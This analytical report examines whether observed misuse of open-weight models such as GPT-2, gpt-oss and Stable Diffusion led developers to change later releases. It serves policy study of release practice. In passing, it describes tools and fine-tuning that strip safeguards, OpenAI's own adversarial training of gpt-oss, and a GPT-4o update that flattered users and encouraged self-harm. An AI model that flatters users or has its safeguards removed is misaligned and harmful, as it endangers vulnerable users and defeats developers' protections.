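# Whether misuse of open-weight AI models has changed their developers' later releases

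## What counts as misuse changing a later release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Some people use such models for things the developer forbade or never wanted. A developer that learns of this can't recall the copies already downloaded, but it can change its next release. Whether developers have done so is hard to establish, because a company may have several reasons at once for changing how it releases models.

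### Weights and hosted access

A language or image model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software can send requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with more than 100 expert contributors, places models on a scale of access. At the closed end is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all. Users could reach Midjourney v7 only through its own application and Claude 4 through an API. OpenAI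 let customers fine-tune GPT-5, meaning train it further on their own data, without giving them its weights. The weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are available for download. People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong in the strict sense. Meta, for example, did not release Llama's training code and attached a restrictive licence.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer that hosts its model can update safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access or shut the system down. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over every copy that someone downloads. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other tools and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out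 that the developer may never know this has happened.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from later that year with over three million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every customer worldwide. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, it did so because the US government had told it that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access, and it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

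In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing. "We accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", they wrote in a post that Android Authority reproduced. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, so the withdrawal failed. Misuse did not prompt the withdrawal, but a developer reacting to misuse would have run into the same problem.

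When a hosting site removes a model, many casual users lose access, though a determined one can still find a copy. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The next model is therefore the main thing a developer still controls. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, advises developers to plan how "identified instances of misuse will inform future development and deployment decisions", especially where they may be unable to reduce access to a model they have already released.

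### What a developer can still choose

A release decision is a developer's choice whether to publish weights, under what licence and with what safeguards. The bluntest change is to withhold the next model's weights and offer hosted access only. There are gentler versions. A developer can give the weights to vetted researchers, or publish smaller models before larger ones, or simply wait. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (That account comes from Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with Z.AI, so it is partly a company describing its own conduct.)

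Changing the licence takes less work than changing the model. A developer can rewrite the acceptable use policy, the part of a model's terms that lists forbidden uses, for the next model without retraining anything. Enforcing the policy is harder, since the developer first has to find out who is breaking it. People who upload altered copies of a model also tend to drop its restrictions.

Technical safeguards differ a lot in how well they work once a model's weights are public. Some developers ship a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Anyone running the model can switch it off, but the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), still counts such add-on safeguards as useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the safeguard into the weights, but fine-tuning on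 a small number of harmful examples can be enough to remove it.

Before training, a developer can filter the data, removing chosen material to make the model worse at a harmful task. Anyone who later tampers with the model then has to teach it the missing knowledge instead of just unlocking it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of tampering on 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in biology. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at handling them and no worse at handling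 other proteins.

Filtering does not always work. A user can give the model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they think it an open question whether filtering can help where harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as in hacking and computer defence. Filtering also works best before the main training run, so a developer that learns of misuse cannot apply it to the model people are misusing. The change appears in a later model, perhaps many months on, when outsiders may no longer connect it with the misuse.

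### Observed misuse, test results and pressure

Observed misuse is harmful or forbidden use that actually happened after a model's release. For example, Casper and colleagues describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material of children.

A test result can look very similar to misuse in a headline. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that strips the safeguards out of open-weight models, removed those of Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). This shows what someone could do with Gemma 4, but not that anyone came to harm. Weidmann also said that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded such models 13 million times. The downloads are closer to evidence of misuse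 because people chose to get the models, but a download count doesn't show what they did with them, and some may have only wanted a model that refuses less.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards, draws nearly the same distinction in *Name it to tame it*. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Unlike an AI incident, observed misuse excludes accidents and includes uses that break the developer's terms even when no one can identify a victim.

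Public and political pressure can build without any misuse. In July 2026 there were reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive denied that the company had ever advocated a ban (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). A Chinese developer that changed its release plans that August could have been reacting to the possible ban rather than to misuse of its models.

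Sometimes a newspaper reports a real case of misuse, legislators write angry letters, and the company changes its licence. Misuse seems to have had an effect in such cases, but only indirectly, and legislators might have written the same letters after an alarming test.

### The four questions

Any claim that misuse changed a later release has to get past four questions:

1. Was there evidence of actual use after release?
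2. Did a later decision differ from the developer's earlier practice?
3. Did the developer itself link the two?
4. Does another explanation (revenue, law, competition, reputation) account for the change as well or better?

Only observed misuse counts here. This excludes fears and laboratory demonstrations, though they may be excellent reasons for a developer to change a later release.

A later release has to be compared with the developer's earlier practice. If a company has always kept its largest models behind an API, releasing another model that way is not a change, even after repeated scandals. A policy that the company settled on before the misuse came to light also cannot be a response to it.

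A developer's own explanation is often the best evidence outsiders will get, but it can mislead. A company may not want to admit in public that its product did harm, so silence proves little. It may also cite safety when its real reason is commercial, because safety sounds better. An explanation that names the misuse and the resulting change probably deserves more trust than a general remark about responsibility.

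The hardest part is ruling out other explanations for a change, because outsiders rarely see the developer's internal discussions. Misuse is a more likely explanation when the change closely fits it. For example, a company that wants revenue has a reason to withhold weights, but no obvious reason to remove one narrow kind of material from its training data. Concern for reputation is harder to separate from misuse, because the misuse may have caused the damage to the company's name.

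An invented company, Larch, publishes the weights of a model that writes business emails. In spring, a bank's fraud team traces several thousand scam messages to altered copies of the model. In autumn, Larch releases a second model only through hosted access, for a monthly fee, and mentions the scams in its announcement. The misuse actually happened, the decision broke with Larch's habit of publishing weights, and Larch linked the two. But Larch had also been running out of money all summer, and two competitors with no scam problem had just started charging for their models. Misuse may have played a part, but the need for revenue explains the change at least as well.

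Suppose instead that Larch removes bank correspondence from the training data and publishes the second model's weights as before, and that the new model is noticeably worse at imitating a bank. The case that misuse changed the release is then much stronger, even if the announcement is vaguer, because the change takes effort and brings in no money. If the scam messages had come from a university experiment, however, there would be no observed misuse, whatever Larch did next.

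Developers may become less cautious as well as more. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by an American developer of open-weight models, includes the advice to "let each release inform the next" and allows that new evidence might justify opening a model the company is holding back today. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which left room for that kind of decision. Evidence of little misuse is in one way easier to act on than evidence of misuse, because it can still affect what the developer does with a larger, unpublished version, whereas evidence of misuse comes too late for the model that people misused.

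A developer that reports little misuse may have searched hard or hardly looked, and outsiders have difficulty telling which because nobody can watch downloaded copies. When a developer opens a model because it found little misuse, any assessment of actual use therefore has to cover how the developer searched and for how long. Some developers may also see plenty of misuse and publish again anyway because they think the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, is small.

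## How OpenAI released GPT-2 and what it did afterwards

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full model. These concerns were about future misuse, since OpenAI had not yet released any version that people could misuse. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model. Before that final release, it said what might change its mind about releasing it.

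### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, which differ in their number of parameters. Larger versions generally write more convincing text.

| Date in 2019 | Weights published | Share of the full model's size | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | 8% | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | 23% | 774M, 1.5B |
| August | 774M | 50% | 1.5B |
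| November | 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) | 100% | none |

Developers call this method staged release, and it gives them time to study each version before they publish a larger one. OpenAI does not seem to have planned it from the start. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI first decided to withhold the full model and moved to a staged release in May. Along with the 355M version, it published a basic tool for detecting text written by its larger models and a collection of such text, which outsiders could study without having the models' weights. By August, four research organisations were also analysing the unreleased full model under partnership agreements.

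OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages about three months apart. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious actors and research possible harms. It adds that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so three months was fairly short.

When OpenAI published the 774M version in August, it said it planned to release the full model "in a few months". It added that it would consider how people used the 774M version, and that malicious use or a partner's findings could change the plan. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report, also warned that actual misuse would affect the timing of later releases.

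Developers rarely state a condition like this in advance. Because OpenAI did, it could not invent the link between misuse and release afterwards, which makes the case unusually easy to check. But OpenAI did not say how much misuse would count, how serious it had to be, or whether it would delay the release or cancel it.

### How OpenAI looked for misuse

*Release Strategies* divides possible misusers into three tiers. The bottom tier is people with little skill and few resources. The middle tier is people who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier is "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue long-term goals.

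For the lower two tiers, OpenAI read forums and chat groups where people often discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. It described the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced its next model, GPT-3. OpenAI found a good deal of discussion about misusing GPT-2 just after the first release, which rose and fell with media coverage. After that, it found fewer people experimenting with misuse and "no successful deployments".

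State-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations on public forums, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no difference in the kinds of operations that might benefit from a language model. They also thought such a model might not be worth much investment yet, because nobody had shown convincingly that it was better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling its output were still at a very early stage.

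In November 2019, OpenAI reported that its search had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no actual instances. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

This evidence has some value, but monitoring forums only finds people who discuss what they are doing. It would have missed a spammer who downloaded the 774M version and told nobody. To catch that spammer, OpenAI would have needed to recognise text generated by GPT-2, and its own research was showing how hard that was.

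### What the partner studies found

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers had a person pick some of the samples from GPT-2's output to imitate a disinformation campaign. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

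A second Cornell survey compared three of the model sizes, with 200 respondents for each. Respondents gave the 355M version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. This time the results made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, because its text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the 774M version, which was already public.

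The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI had published the 774M version itself. Each stage of a staged release raises the baseline for the next, so every step can look small even when the difference between the first and last models is large.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) simulated how an extremist group might misuse GPT-2. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could then produce propaganda for each. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on this text, though CTEC thought they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

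OpenAI built its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said that a detector in practical use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A less accurate one would wrongly flag many human posts. For example, if a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text even harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

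### Did the lack of misuse decide the release?

There is some direct evidence that OpenAI's observations of how GPT-2 was used influenced its next release. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the August report, OpenAI had monitored carefully and found no attempts at malicious use, but had seen several beneficial uses, including code completion and grammar help. It therefore judged that releasing the 774M version would do more good than harm. Most developers don't draw this connection between the use they observe and what they release next.

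The connection between monitoring and release is weaker for the full model. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the model within a few months, and it did so. OpenAI wrote in November that it had "continued with our original staged release plan" to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The monitoring did not change that plan, although different findings might have.

OpenAI also had a reason, largely unrelated to the findings, to complete the staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Stopping the release halfway would have provided a less complete example.

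Other people's models probably mattered more. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest GPT-2. Some of these groups also limited their releases. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did not at first release the large versions of their model Grover, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own. But Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, recreated GPT-2 as an open-source model and argued that withholding the original did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful in this case because GPT-2 was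 so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model despite evidence that it could be dangerous. It knew that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda and that its detector fell well short of its own standard, and it gave better detection as one purpose of publishing. Evidence of actual misuse might have stopped the release, but one can only guess. A disinformation campaign that investigators had traced to the 774M version in October would probably have delayed the full model, if only because OpenAI had said so publicly two months earlier. A few batches of spam probably would not have. Even in a serious case, it would have been unclear what a delay could achieve, since larger models were already available elsewhere.

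In a later comment on open model weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that it had become confident enough to release GPT-2's full weights. That is plausible, but OpenAI could observe only some of the ways people used the model, so it might have found no misuse in nine months even if some had occurred.

### Why GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers

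OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. In June 2020 the company began offering it through an API without publishing the weights, though it had published those of the largest GPT-2 seven months earlier.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models' weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). If harmful uses of an open-source model appear, "access cannot be adjusted", according to the company's announcement, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI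 launches an API to commercialize its research*.

OpenAI's stated reasons for not publishing GPT-3 included misuse, but only as something that might happen. The GPT-3 paper had just reported that OpenAI knew of no successful misuse of language models since GPT-2's release. It judged the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors "not immediate", though significantly more reliable models could change this. A decision based on observed misuse would therefore have favoured publishing GPT-3 too. The decision is better explained by GPT-3's greater ability, the cost of running it and OpenAI's need for income, which was the first reason OpenAI listed.

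The extremism researchers at CTEC also tested GPT-3 and got more worrying results than they had with GPT-2. They had fine-tuned GPT-2, but *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that prompts could get GPT-3 to answer questions as a committed QAnon believer would, or to fake a casual discussion of genocide in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum. GPT-3 would also write antisemitic text in Russian when the prompt was in English. These results suggest that OpenAI was right to be more careful with GPT-3, but they cannot have caused that decision because CTEC published them in September 2020, three months after the API opened.

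### The misuse OpenAI did see

Once customers were using GPT-3 on OpenAI's own servers, the company no longer had to rely on forums to learn about misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes were much more varied than the political disinformation OpenAI had worried about most, and included promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

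These discoveries changed how OpenAI ran the service. It had first designed its rules and detection system around risks such as misleading political content and malware, and it adapted them as it found other kinds of abuse. It admitted that it had been slow to act in some cases because it had no clear policy on them. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial of longer outputs showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content were the greater danger.

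Some of the changes affected later models. OpenAI had found that existing academic tests often missed the risks it saw in practice, so it built its own measures of toxic output and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for hate speech, erotic content, violence and other material its policy forbade. It used the classifiers to remove such material from training data. OpenAI said it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project, and that it had put more work into filtering for later models.

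OpenAI also loosened some restrictions because of what it learned. It ended the waiting list for its API after, in its words, "building more confidence in our ability to effectively detect and respond to misuse". Its reasoning was similar for the later stages of GPT-2's release, but it had far better evidence this time because it could observe how people used the API.

All of this concerns GPT-3, a hosted model, so it does not show that misuse of an open-weight model changed a later release. It does cast doubt on the search for misuse of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had looked mainly for fraudsters on forums and signs of organised disinformation. Once it could see how people were using GPT-3, it found that much of the misuse was pettier and odder, and included kinds it had not anticipated. People could have misused GPT-2 in similar ways without OpenAI finding out. But GPT-3 was far more capable,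 so people had more reason to misuse it, and the hundreds of cases from 2020 to 2022 do not prove that GPT-2 had hidden ones.

### The return to open weights with gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both at once rather than in stages, under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, along with a usage policy. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their tests, OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that it would have no way to revoke access.

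OpenAI had published a small version of GPT-2 first and waited to see what people did with it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, it tested the worst that others might do by training harmful versions itself, which it kept private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

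The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material on laboratory work, including protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

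OpenAI judged the results against the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, the researchers used o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below the threshold.

- In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It passed the human expert baseline on long written questions about creating biological threats, but still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3.
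- In hacking, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. Neither could complete any of the exercises that simulate a whole network unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones, which might be practical for someone searching code offline but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

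OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. Outside reviewers, including the AI evaluation group METR, had sent 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

OpenAI also assessed whether gpt-oss would greatly increase the most dangerous biological abilities of open-weight models. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, then added two other Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, when they came out partway through the assessment. On most tests, at least one of these models came close to gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Other developers' releases had made it easier for OpenAI to justify its own, as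 they had in 2019.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison and counts against releasing it. They also acknowledge gaps that favor release. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and better tools might have got more out of the model. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single step looking large. The Cornell scores for GPT-2 had shown the same problem on a small scale.

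Wallace and colleagues write that these findings, which came from laboratory tests, "contributed to our decision to release the model". Experience with real users played only a small part. The researchers knew that people had published "uncensored" versions of other companies' open-weight models, which is partly why they assumed someone would strip the refusals from gpt-oss. OpenAI also checked the models' refusals on conversations designed to resemble real use of its products. Neither is a case of observed misuse of an earlier OpenAI open-weight model changing the company's decision.

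The tests explain why OpenAI thought it could publish gpt-oss, but not why it wanted to. The model card mentions customisation and the value of open models for health care in places where cost and privacy matter. Competition is another obvious possible reason, since Chinese companies had released many strong open-weight models by then.

OpenAI's next open-weight release, in October 2025, was gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to judge whether text breaks a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI offered them as tools for content moderation, not as a correction of gpt-oss. It kept its leading models on its own servers. In the autumn of 2026, its *Release* page listed GPT-6, which it was rolling out in ChatGPT, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sold through its API.

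## How Stability AI changed its training data and its licences

Stable Diffusion is a family of AI models that make pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights in August 2022 for anyone to download. Three months later, the company removed sexually explicit images from the training data for version 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to stop people from making sexual abuse imagery of children. Stability therefore changed an open-weight model and named a kind of misuse as the reason, which OpenAI never did with GPT-2. It is much less clear whether that misuse had already happened.

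Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US government, attributes version 1.0 of Stable Diffusion to CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, and version 1.5 to Runway, a New York company. It dates Stability's exclusive control from version 2.0. But Stability donated computing power for the earlier versions and announced the August release as its own. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* names Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as the developers of version 2.0, and Runway's chief executive credited the same two researchers with the original model. It therefore seems fair to treat version 2.0 as a later release by the same developer.

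### The first release and what people did with it

Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two protections, described in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and the software included a classifier that blocked unwanted images by default, though users could easily adjust it. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* reverse-engineered the classifier and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. The paper also found it easy to get disturbing images past the classifier.

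Reports of misuse came within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office that people had posted AI-generated photos of violently beaten Asian women in online chat rooms. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, also cited reports of several threads on the forum 4chan devoted to pornography made with Stable Diffusion, some of it showing real people. Before the release, Mostaque had told users who wanted explicit or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs" (graphics processors).

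These are second-hand reports of observed misuse. Eshoo was more careful about abuse imagery. She called it "plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic images of real minors, and said nobody could know the extent because the model ran on users' own computers. She asked the government to consider using export controls against such releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), which dates her call to 22 September, opposed the idea.

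Firmer evidence of abuse imagery came in June 2023, when the child-safety non-profit Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make it. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities it sampled. In a later update the share was still around 1%, but 82.8% of the AI images sampled looked photorealistic, up from 66%. This is strong evidence of observed misuse, but it first appeared seven months after Stability released version 2.0.

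### The dispute over version 1.5

By October 2022, users were complaining that Stability had been promising version 1.5 for weeks. Runway then published the weights itself on Hugging Face, and Stability asked the site to take them down, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, julien-c asked both companies on Hugging Face's behalf to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for the computing power. Stability withdrew its request.

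Some commenters on the thread had read an article about the delay. They understood Stability to be saying that it first had to make pornographic deepfakes and similar images harder to produce, and one of them blamed Eshoo. If they read it correctly, Stability changed its release plans, and the immediate cause was political pressure. Eshoo's letter described some misuse that had already happened, so misuse may have contributed indirectly.

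Stability's delay of version 1.5 failed because a collaborator had the same weights and published them. One commenter argued that the licence allowed this anyway, because version 1.5 was a further-trained copy of earlier versions and the licence gave everyone a permanent right to distribute such copies. Version 1.5 became the version that offenders used most.

### How Stability filtered the data for version 2.0

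Stable Diffusion was trained on images paired with captions. Most of the pairs came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web, which the non-profit LAION compiled with funding from Stability and Hugging Face. LAION also built a classifier that gives each image a score from 0 to 1, called "punsafe", for how likely it is to be explicit.

For version 2.0, Stability set the threshold at 0.1 and left out images that scored higher. The model card calls this setting "conservative" because it excludes even some images that the classifier is fairly sure are harmless. Suppose a photograph of a church scores 0.01, a family on a beach 0.3 and a pornographic picture 0.99. A threshold of 0.1 would keep only the church in the training data, while a threshold of 0.98 would also keep the family.

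Removing abuse images alone would not have been enough, because an image model can combine things it has only seen separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to put the two together. Mostaque gave this reason for the filter on Discord, a chat service, where he wrote that an open model could not contain both, "so get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw" ("not safe for work", meaning explicit material). According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he added that no critic had given him a good reason to publish a model containing both.

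Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch on the filtered data. Mostaque said it was difficult to remove content that a model had already learned, and much easier to add content later. He compared the new model to a pizza base, to which users could add their own toppings through fine-tuning. He meant the comparison to reassure people who had lost features they liked, but someone could also use fine-tuning to undo the filter.

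### Had the misuse happened, or did Stability fear it?

Mostaque's explanation is about what a model with both kinds of image would make possible. He did not mention anyone who had made abuse imagery with version 1, or say that Stability had found any. The company's later statements are also about misuse that it feared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Brooks (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee on Stability's behalf that filtering the data "can help to prevent users from generating harmful images". In its 2024 submission to the government, Stability called data filtering part of a "first line of defense" against misuse.

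Stability AI may still have been reacting to misuse that had already happened. People had reportedly been using the first version to make pornography of real people, and Eshoo had complained about it two months before version 2.0 came out. Removing explicit images from the training data also makes such pictures harder to produce. A company in this position might prefer to talk about preventing future crimes rather than admit that its product had already helped people harm others.

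The timing suggests that Stability decided to filter its training data before outsiders had published much about abuse imagery. It released the new model only three months after the first one, and it must have made the decision some weeks before the release, because it had to filter the data before training. Stability could have known more than the public did, but nothing it said shows this.

Fear of lawsuits is the main rival explanation. Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating living artists and producing photorealistic images of celebrities, two abilities that had brought Stability criticism. Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* reports that some people saw the changes as an attempt at legal protection. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume that legal worries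 motivated the changes affecting artists and celebrities. *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) reports that Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked whether the company was trying to reduce its legal risk.

But Mostaque said that Stability had not removed artists' work from the training data. He blamed the weaker imitations on a new text encoder, the part of the system that turns a written request into numbers the image model can use. Stability had replaced OpenAI's encoder with one trained on LAION's data, which included fewer artists and celebrities. If he was right, explicit material was the only material Stability deliberately filtered out for its content. A company worried mainly about copyright would have had more reason to remove artists' work. This choice supports Mostaque's account that sexual misuse was the concern, though it can't show whether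 a real case prompted the filter.

### The protest and the looser filter

Many users were angry. One complained that Stability had "nerfed" the model (gaming slang for weakening it), and others called the change censorship. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Less concerned users pointed out that people could fine-tune the model to produce explicit content again and that the earlier versions still worked.

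Stability released version 2.1 on 7 December, two weeks after version 2.0. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it explained that the strict filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data, which made good pictures of people harder to get. Stability said it had "listened to our users and adjusted the filters". The adjusted filter still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer harmless pictures.

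The new threshold was 0.98, so the filter now excluded only images that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and 155,000 at the new one. Counting the steps listed for version 2.0, about 8% of the finished model's training used the looser filter. During those last steps, the training data could include many images that Stability had judged too risky a few weeks earlier.

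Stability loosened its training-data filter to get better pictures of people. In doing so it gave up much of its margin of safety, though it did not bring back the pornography that some users wanted. It said openly that it loosened the filter because users had complained. It never linked the original filter to actual misuse as plainly.

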